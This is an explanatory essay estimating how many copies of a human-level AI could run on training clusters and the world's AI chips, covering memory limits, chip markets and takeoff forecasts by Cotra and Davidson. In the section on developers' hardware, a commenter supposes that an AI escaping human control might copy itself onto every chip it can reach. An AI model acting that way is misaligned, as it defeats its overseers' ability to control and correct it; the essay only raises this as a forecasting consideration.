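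Another standard uses the computation a human brain does instead of words. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. Some researchers prefer 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Other estimates are as high as 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP/s. At those levels, a cluster that had just finished a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP could run only 100 to 1,000 copies, so there would be hardly any overhang.

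With Carlsmith's figure, the brain method gives far fewer copies than the word method for today's models and about the same number for much larger ones. GPT-4's training cluster could run 3,000 brains, compared with Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies. After a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, the estimates are 100 million brains and 77 million copies. They are close because, under the Chinchilla rule, each copy of a model that large needs about as much compute as a brain.

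Denain and colleagues tried a third standard, the tokens a model actually uses to do a person's work. They estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on figures on ChatGPT's use and the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had for running models in the autumn of 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so simple division gives 80 million digital workers.

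Denain and colleagues also used tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, they estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

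They also used Carlsmith's brain figure to estimate how many workers the same hardware could run, and got about 100,000. That is 70 times fewer than 7 million, although they write 500 times. Part of the gap comes from working hours, because the brain calculation assumes each worker thinks for 24 hours a day, while the token calculation assumes eight. With an eight-hour day, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers.

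Any conversion from copies to people has to account for working hours. A copy can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40. Li and Bye (2026) use this ratio in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, which estimates that the AI chips built from 2025 to 2027 could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran leading models nonstop. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents behind those hours at 33 million to 171 million. Stewart Hunter and Taylor multiply by three instead, assuming an eight-hour day and making no allowance for weekends. They considered counting AI's constant motivation as a further advantage, but decided that its odd habits, such as getting stuck in loops, might cancel the gain.

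Speed is harder to convert into a number of workers. By the formula, one copy that writes 100 tokens a second uses as much computation as ten copies that write 10 each. The ten copies can do ten jobs at once, but the single copy finishes a long chain of steps in a tenth of the time, which is worth more when each step depends on the one before. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, part of the background research for the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. That converts to 50 million workers at human speed, though they wouldn't behave much like a million very fast researchers.

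A conversion to human workers also assumes that the model can do the job. Denain and colleagues limit their conversion to tasks GPT-5 could already perform. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

### Memory, and a check against real hardware

The formula accounts only for a chip's arithmetic. The chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on, and when it runs a language model it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

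An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 140 billion FLOP per token, so the chip should produce about 7,000 tokens a second. In practice it produces about 2,000. Meta trained the model on about 24,000 of these chips, which could therefore run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second, instead of the 4.3 million calculated from the theoretical speed.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this in much more detail for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Like V4-Pro, it has a mixture-of-experts design, but when a rack serves many users at once, their tokens together need nearly all the parameters. The chips therefore have to read all 500 gigabytes for every round of new tokens, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds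 at the rack's top speed of 576 terabytes a second.

Reading the parameters from memory takes as long for one user as for 500, so operators collect requests and answer hundreds of them together, which spreads the reading time across many users. In Epoch AI's model, with 8,000 input tokens per request, memory remains the limit until there are about 870 simultaneous users.

Each of those users also adds to what the chips must read. For every conversation, the chips keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, the cache is about 280 megabytes when the text is 8,500 tokens long, and it grows in proportion to the text. An agent with 128,000 tokens of documents and past work needs a cache of over 4 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of it in every round. If each round produced one token per agent, that reading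 alone would limit a rack to fewer than 140,000 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

Operators can get around some of this. While the chips wait on memory for one group of users, they can process the input of the next. A small helper model can also draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in a single pass, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Allowing for both techniques, Epoch AI estimated that a rack could produce 640,000 tokens a second. It then compared its calculation with 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. The real systems achieved about 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second.

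Applying the formula for N to this rack requires the speed it would sustain in training, since that is what T ÷ d measures. Dean puts each chip at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit numbers commonly used for training. If the 72 chips sustain the usual 40% to 70% of that, the rack trains at about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, according to an Epoch AI post on the page *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so it needs 64 billion FLOP per token. The formula therefore gives 1.1 to 2 million tokens a second, three to five times too many.

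That error is modest by the standards of this subject, but it applies to short texts. Epoch AI also estimated how much all the world's chips of this generation could produce together at the end of 2025. The total is 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens, and 500 million with 128,000. If one rack's output falls in the same proportion, the formula overstates the count by 9 to 16 times at 25,000 input tokens and by 110 to 200 times at 128,000.

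Those errors would reduce Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to somewhere between 60,000 and 110,000 for short texts and perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 for the longest. The low figures are probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI's calculation has the chips process the whole input afresh for each request, whereas an agent that returns to the same documents all day can reuse most of its cache. Still, a copy that does a professional's job has to hold a lot of information in memory, so a count that ignores memory will be noticeably too high.

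The problem could get worse with larger models. Suppose human-level AI needed 100 trillion parameters and each copy's private cache took 1% as much memory as the parameters, or about a terabyte. The caches for a million copies would fill the memory of more than 10 million H100s, even if the arithmetic needed only a fraction of those chips.

Li and Bye estimate the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve, without using FLOP. For leading models, this gives the 33 million to 171 million agents above. At the serving speeds of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many. These figures cover nearly three years of the world's chip production, far more hardware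 than any one company has used for training.

Chipmakers have responded to the bottleneck by giving newer chips more and faster memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If capacity keeps growing faster than raw speed, the number of copies that can actually run will move closer to the number the formula gives.

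## How much of the world's hardware could run the copies

The formula for N covers only the computers that trained the model, which are a small part of the world's AI hardware. Including the rest requires three more quantities.

The compute stock, W, is the combined speed in FLOP/s of all the AI-capable hardware in the world at a given date. The training share, f, is the fraction of W that the largest training run uses. The available share, a, is the fraction that someone could turn to running the new model. If one copy needs r FLOP/s:

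N = a × W / r

The training cluster's speed, T / d, is f × W, so a developer with only that cluster has a = f, and N is again T / (d × r). A developer with more hardware can run a / f times as many copies. Suppose the training run used 1% of the world's chips, and those chips can run 100,000 copies. With 20% of the world's chips, the developer could run 2 million.

### The developer's own computers, or everyone's?

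In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor left most of the world's chips out of their estimate. They argued that a company that built AGI would be competing fiercely with its rivals for chips, so it couldn't easily get more. If a government built AGI, security rules would probably keep the AGI off machines outside the project. To allow for several successful projects, they suggested multiplying the estimate by two for the US and China, or by three for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

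A critic replied in the comments that the world's stock of hardware matters more for almost every purpose. Suppose only Company A can make an AI that does any remote job as well as a skilled person, and Company C rents out computers. Company A can earn far more from an hour of computing than anyone else, so it can outbid Company C's other customers, spend the profits on more computers, and keep expanding until its AI runs on most of the world's chips. If Company B has an equally good AI, A and B bid against each other, and Company C's computers run AGI whichever of them wins.

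The incentive to rent chips could be strong. If an H100 rents for roughly $2.50 an hour, a year costs about $22,000. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 can run one copy, which could work all 8,760 hours of the year. Even at $25 an hour, its work would bring in $219,000, ten times the rent. The margin would shrink as copies multiplied and the price of their work fell, but until then Company A could pay several times the market rate for chips.

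The critic also described ways for AGI to spread without anyone paying for it. Someone might leak or steal the parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware could then run. An AI that escaped human control might copy itself onto as many chips as it could reach. Competitors might also build their own AGI a few months later. A government that kept its AGI on its own servers would therefore delay the spread by only a few months.

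Another commenter answered that Company A's revenue depends on how fast its customers decide to buy, and that the cloud company has already promised much of its hardware to others. The usual customers would still be bidding in the first round of buying, so Company A would probably get only a small part of the total. The commenter argued that AI will already have transformed the economy by the time one company can outbid the rest of the world for computing.

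Stewart Hunter and Taylor agreed that long contracts would tie up some of the hardware. They expected the developer's share to grow, but couldn't say how fast. They also thought that a barely general AI would be less likely to escape. The critic accepted that AGI might run only on its developer's computers for a time, but doubted that anything decisive would happen during that period. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how long a would stay low.

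### The world's stock of AI chips

Most estimates of W come from Epoch AI, which counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about double its 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million of these were in operation if the delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. That puts W at 2.4 to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up most of the world's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the count doesn't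 subtract retired chips, but the stock is growing so fast that these hardly matter.

The stock tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

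If the total keeps growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Li measured, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, of which 32 to 41 million would be running, given the same installation delays. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 very large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies 44 million were deployed in July, more than the 32 to 41 million above, but the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction, so the true number was probably lower.

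Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, so a Chinese developer limited to chips inside China would have an *a* of roughly 10% at most. The US government could order owners to hand over their chips, so *a* wouldn't necessarily stay low if a government controlled AGI, although Stewart Hunter and Taylor assumed it would.

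### Who uses the chips, and for what

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use only part of what their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware each leading developer used in December 2025, whoever owned it. The shares below divide the central estimates by 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

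| Developer | H100-equivalents used (90% range) | Share of the world's running chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4–5% |

The five together used 38% to 51% of the running stock. Most of the rest went to smaller AI companies, image and video generators, biology and robotics models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

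If AGI had arrived that December, no developer could have started with much more than 15% of the world's chips, even if it had stopped using its chips for anything else. If three projects had succeeded, the total would have been less than three times as large, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together used 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone.

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Stewart Hunter and Taylor used a similar even split to assume that as many chips would be available for running AGI as for the training run. That assumption holds only if a single run uses the entire research half. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and only a minority for final training runs, a pattern Epoch AI also found at other companies. A developer's existing computers can therefore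 run many more copies than its training cluster alone.

### Buying more in a tight market

OpenAI has increased its share of the world's chips fairly slowly. Its fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, while the total sold worldwide tripled, so its share of all chips sold rose from about 6% to about 9%. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two largest developers start with 20% between them, and their combined share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach 80% in about five.

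Anthropic's experience in 2026 is closer to the critic's Company A. Demand for its coding agents raised its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic then sought more chips. Its spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. It expanded its deals with Amazon and Google, added the cloud company CoreWeave, and agreed to rent all 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, along with part of its successor, Colossus 2.

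SpaceXAI and Google compete with Anthropic, yet they are willing to rent hardware to it. This counts strongly against the assumption that rivals would keep their hardware out of reach, at least when the price is high enough. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the Memphis capacity. If that covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid on average in 2024. The capacity also includes part of Colossus 2, so the actual hourly price is lower by an unknown amount.

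So a very successful company could triple its spending on computing in two quarters and still have nowhere near most of the world's chips. Sellers of AGI could bid higher because they would have much more to offer their customers, but they would still be buying in a market with little to spare. By May 2026, the price of an hour of GPU time had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes even that as too little to meet demand. Token use was growing about tenfold a year, according to proxies collected by Epoch AI, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold.

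A shortage makes sellers more likely to accept a high price, but it also means that the chips are already in use. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its hardware on long-term contracts. Buyers have also reserved much of the capacity that doesn't exist yet. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) report in *Datacenters 2027* that by October 2026, companies had signed leases worth $1.3 trillion that year and 60 gigawatts of data centres were under construction. They warn that the shortage could move from buildings to chips.

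Lack of money is probably a smaller obstacle. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on a leading developer's growth. That removes one reason to expect a slow takeover of the world's chips. The existing rental contracts are still an obstacle, because a buyer can shorten them only by paying the current tenants to leave.

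### Switching chips from other work

Most AI chips can both train and run models. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, for both (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). The major developers also now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and running models. Loading the new model is quick. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, for example, would fill less than 4% of the 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory in a GB200 rack. Older chips that are too slow for a leading training run may still be useful for running the finished model.

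The software takes longer, because engineers have to adapt a model to each type of chip before it runs efficiently. A developer that uses only one type therefore can't immediately make good use of the others. Anthropic already uses Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia. The H100-equivalent is also a less reliable unit after the switch because it ignores memory, and Epoch AI warns that two chips with the same rating may differ in usefulness.

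Some of the chips that run an AI company's models are outside its control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on hardware that may amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from those customers. Microsoft would decide whether those chips switched to a new model, and on what terms.

Switching the company's own chips to running copies would interrupt two kinds of work, one of which is serving users. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute served roughly a billion users. They would still want answers, but the company could give them answers that take less compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that when capacity runs short, companies already limit how much subscribers can use, send simple questions to smaller models, or make a smaller model the default, as Anthropic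 has done with Claude Sonnet. Each of these measures frees chips within days.

The other half went to research. Taking those chips would stop the experiments that lead to better models, and a company that had just built AGI would probably want to run more experiments, with copies of the AGI helping. Moving much of this capacity to paying customers might take weeks or months, mostly because the company would first have to find them.

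Freeing hardware outside the AI labs would cost more. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which bring in most of its revenue. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves companies with contracts for compute and also runs Google's own AI services for businesses.

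### OpenAI in December 2026

The figures above are enough to roughly calculate a and f for one leading developer today. The 2025 numbers are the latest careful estimates, so the calculation extends them by a year.

1. About 32 to 41 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide.
2. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected its computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, because it planned to triple its spending and newer chips do more per dollar. That gives about 7 million, or 5 to 8.8 million if the 90% range from 2025 grows at the same rate.
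3. If OpenAI turned all of them over to a new model, a would be 17% to 22%. The wider range for its fleet stretches this to between 12% and 27%. If it kept half its chips for existing users, a would be 9% to 11%.
4. Nobody outside the company knows how large its biggest training run is, but f has limits at both ends. For the lower one, take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and increase it 4.5-fold, in line with the trend in leading models. Over 100 days, chips that sustain 40% to 70% of their rated 16-bit speed could do it with 74,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, so f would be 0.2% to 0.4%.
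5. For the upper limit, suppose that one run filled the largest data centre in the world. That record stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The trend implies about 1.45 million today, which would make f 3.5% to 4.5%. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but a run much larger than this would take more than a fifth of OpenAI's fleet.

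We can find a / f without W by dividing the 7 million chips by the number in the training run. OpenAI could run between 5 and 95 times as many copies on its whole fleet as on the cluster that trained the model. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about one H100 at its rated speed, the fleet could run around 7 million copies and the training cluster 74,000 to 1.45 million.

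## The argument that low requirements make AI both early and abrupt

OpenAI's chips could run about seven million copies of a human-level AI today, if anyone had trained one. When someone will depends on how much training it takes, and some forecasters think the same number also affects how sudden the change will be. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Some amount of effective compute, the training requirement, would be enough to train AGI.
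2. The effective compute of the largest training run keeps growing, because chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and developers spend more. The lower the requirement, the sooner a training run reaches it.
3. A low requirement limits how much harder it can be to train AI that does every cognitive task than AI that does only some of them.
4. If developers get to partial automation early, their largest runs will still use a small share of the world's chips, so they can scale up quickly by using a larger share.
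5. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the owner can start a great many copies as soon as training ends.
6. A low requirement therefore makes advanced AI arrive both early and abruptly.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out how the training requirement affects when advanced AI arrives. Davidson linked the requirement to takeoff speed through the distance between partial and full automation and the share of the world's chips used for training. The runtime compute overhang is the copies of a trained AI that the available compute could run.

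### From a requirement to a date

Ajeya Cotra's forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's summary of the forecast defines this as a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described this change as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The definition assumes many copies and doesn't require the model to match humans at everything.

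Cotra first estimated the compute needed to run a transformative model, starting from Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain. The model might need only a tenth of that, because it wouldn't have to do everything a brain does. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (eyes still outperform cameras on several measures), and Cotra thought AI might need a couple of orders of magnitude more compute for this reason. Together, the two adjustments gave about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A copy working at human pace would therefore need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

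Training compute then follows from a multiplication:

Training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The time per data point is the horizon length, or how long it takes to tell whether a change has helped. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. If the model needs one data point per parameter and each lasts 30 subjective seconds, training it would take 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 10³².

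Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It is very short for next-word prediction, but some human abilities may come from natural selection, where feedback takes years. Cotra therefore considered horizons from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years). According to Epoch AI, the resulting training requirements centre on 10³² FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra gave these three cases a combined weight of 65%.

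Cotra gave another 25% to three other estimates based on biology. Training would need about 10²⁸ FLOP if it takes as much computation as a brain does while a person grows up, about 10⁴¹ if it takes as much as all of evolution since the first neurons, and about 10³³ if the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates were far too low.

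To convert a training requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. At those rates, effective compute doubles about 1.3 times a year, so lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, would bring the date forward by about 13 years. If spending had already reached Cotra's limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest country, only prices and algorithms would still be improving, and the same reduction would bring the date forward by nearly 21 years.

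The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra also changed some of the inputs during the interview. Removing all algorithmic progress cut the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, and making spending double every year raised it to 25%. Both effects are small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest biological estimates.

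When Filan asked whether the analysis had implications for takeoff speed, Cotra answered "Not super directly". She expected at least some gradualness but took no view on whether a slow rise would end in a sharp one. That expectation made her forecast later. She gave less weight to very low requirements, partly because, if a transformative model needed so little compute, lucrative earlier applications would probably already exist. She thought her forecast would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, without her assumptions of gradual progress and reasonably efficient markets.

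### From a requirement to a speed

Davidson used Cotra's estimates of the training requirement to study takeoff speed. The "effective FLOP gap" is the distance to cover during takeoff, measured as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, but anything from 10 to 100 million seemed plausible.

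The evidence for any particular size of gap is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparing human brains gives a smaller estimate. People with brains 10% bigger score about five IQ points higher, so, extrapolating far beyond the data, a brain ten times as big would mean a score about 120 points higher. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much training compute, so if 120 points is enough to cross the gap, the gap might be only 100-fold. But the gap could be larger if AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, because it could then do 20% of them long before it could do the rest.

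A low training requirement rules out the largest gaps. Davidson thought AI would need more than 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, to do 20% of cognitive tasks. If full automation takes 10³⁶, the gap between the two requirements must be less than a factor of a billion. If it takes 10³¹, the gap must be less than a factor of 10,000, which is Davidson's best guess for its size.

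The training requirement also affects how fast developers can cross the gap. Spending on the largest run depends on how much the world spends on AI chips and on the share of those chips that the run uses. Total spending can't grow very fast, because factories take years to build, but a developer can raise its share by renting or buying chips that already exist. If AGI is easy to train, developers will start crossing the gap while that share is still small, which leaves them room to scale up quickly.

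Davidson first estimated how quickly the gap would be crossed if AI did not help with research. The effective compute of the largest run would grow about fivefold a year while the share was still rising, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. A 10,000-fold gap would take around eight years to cross, and a 100-fold gap only two or three. The smaller gap spans half as many orders of magnitude but takes only about a third of the time, because a rising share can cover much of it.

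The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power has less room to grow now than in 2023, when Davidson estimated that it could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. In the simulations, the share levels off at about 10%. OpenAI's largest run probably uses between 0.2% and 4.5% today, which leaves a factor of 2 to 50. A low requirement would still mean a small gap, but developers could no longer cross several orders of magnitude just by using more of the existing chips.

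AI can also speed up the research itself. If AI does half the tasks in a research project and keeps up with its share, people can concentrate on the other half, and the project moves at least twice as fast. In the full model, with Davidson's best guesses for every input, takeoff lasted about 12 years when only people did the research and about five when AI helped.

### Where the copies come in

The distance and the training share affect how long it takes to get from partial automation to AGI. The overhang affects how many copies can start work once AGI exists, which is a different kind of abruptness. A company might take ten years to get from partial automation to AGI and then start 100 million copies in a week. Another might take six months but end up with a model so expensive to run that it could afford only a few hundred copies.

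Davidson's measure of takeoff covers both, but running compute was rarely the limit in the simulations, and a single division shows why. With his median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running one copy, the computers that did the training could run:

N = 10³⁶ / (10⁷ × 10¹⁶) = 10¹³ copies

That is ten trillion, which agrees with Davidson's own rough figure, and it is more than 1,000 copies for every person alive. A small fraction of them could replace all human cognitive work, so having the rest doesn't bring full automation any closer. The simulated takeoff speeds therefore depend mainly on the size of the gap, the growth of training runs and the help that AI gives to research. They would hardly change if the overhang were ten times smaller. (Davidson also considered using the surplus to let weaker models think for longer, which moved the date forward by about five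 years, and warned that a requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP might leave too few copies to speed up research much.)

The copies matter more after AGI, when Davidson estimates they could increase the labour going into AI software research more than tenfold. Human effort alone was already doubling software efficiency about once a year, and with the added labour the next doubling might take a month or less. Davidson therefore expected superintelligence, AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI unless people chose to slow down. Progress could be slower if it depended on experiments that needed a lot of compute, or if each new system took months to train.

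### What the simulations found

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each with a different combination of inputs, to allow for uncertainty, then repeated them with a much lower range of training requirements. The dates are in decimal years, so 2033.7 is late in 2033.

| Result | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Date of full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027 |
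| Date of full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Date of full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The lower requirement brought the median date forward from 2043 to about 2034 and shortened the median takeoff by about 40%. This supports the argument, but the difference between the columns is small compared with the range within each one. Even with the lower requirement, a tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted more than six years.

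The effect is weaker for AI research. The median time between when AI could readily automate 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research and when it could automate all of them falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7. The 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 years to 1.7. Someone who cares mostly about how suddenly AI takes over its own development therefore has much less reason to worry about a low requirement than the headline numbers suggest.

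Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in using new systems. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25% with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and about 40% with 10³¹. The chance of one lasting less than three years rises from 50% to 70%. These estimates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and Davidson cautioned that further evidence could easily change them.

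### Early and slow

If the training requirement stays the same, full automation arrives earlier when takeoff is *slower*. Suppose full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP. If automating 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times less compute, AI can do those tasks after a training run of 10³². If it takes a million times less, a run of 10³⁰ is enough, and developers can afford that years earlier. AI then has more time to speed up research and attract investment, so the run of 10³⁶ also happens sooner.

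When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years without changing the training requirement, full automation arrived three years later than before. An early AGI would therefore probably be abrupt if it came early because it was easy to train, but takeoff would be slow if AGI came early because weaker systems had long been helping researchers.

This relationship also holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't delay AI in some other way. One critic of the model gives the example of a shortage of good training data for harder tasks. AI might automate the easy tasks and then stall, and investors might lose interest. AGI would then arrive late and takeoff would be slow, even if training it took only modest compute. Davidson thought adding data to the model could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could get more data.

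The same critic found a more technical problem in the code. The model calculates the requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but the first 20% are no harder. They would enter this by raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 10,000 to 10 million. The requirement for 20% stays at 10³², as it should. But the requirement for 5% falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, although nothing about the easiest tasks has changed. In the model, investment surges when AI can automate 6% of tasks, and this now happens about two and a half years sooner. The model can therefore mislead anyone about dates if their views on easy and hard tasks don't fit its formula.

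### Newer estimates

Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. One forecaster later updated Davidson's model with newer data, in which the effective compute of leading AI models was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.5-fold implied by the original settings. This change alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

The forecaster also replaced the estimate based on brains with one based on existing AI. The leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP (counted in 2022 algorithms), and the forecaster judged that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess was that going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, full automation would therefore require about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, which is between the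 two medians Davidson had simulated. With both changes, the model predicted full automation in late 2028.

That estimate depends heavily on the 2.5%, a judgement about what AI could do that tests support only indirectly. When the forecaster assumed 1% instead, along with a wider gap, the requirement rose to about 10³⁵ FLOP. The guesses, combined with different assumptions about future growth, gave dates from 2026 to 2035, and the earliest now looks wrong.

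In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated the requirement differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts as extrapolations anchored by the human brain, and argues that AI's benchmark results are now better evidence. The group starts with METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, extends the trend, and guesses how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how much effective compute that would take, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research.

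One of the forecasters put the median date for fully automated coding at mid-2032, later than the model's result of late 2030, to allow for possible mistakes and shortages of data. The forecaster gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. These odds can't be compared directly with Davidson's, which cover the time AI takes to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them.

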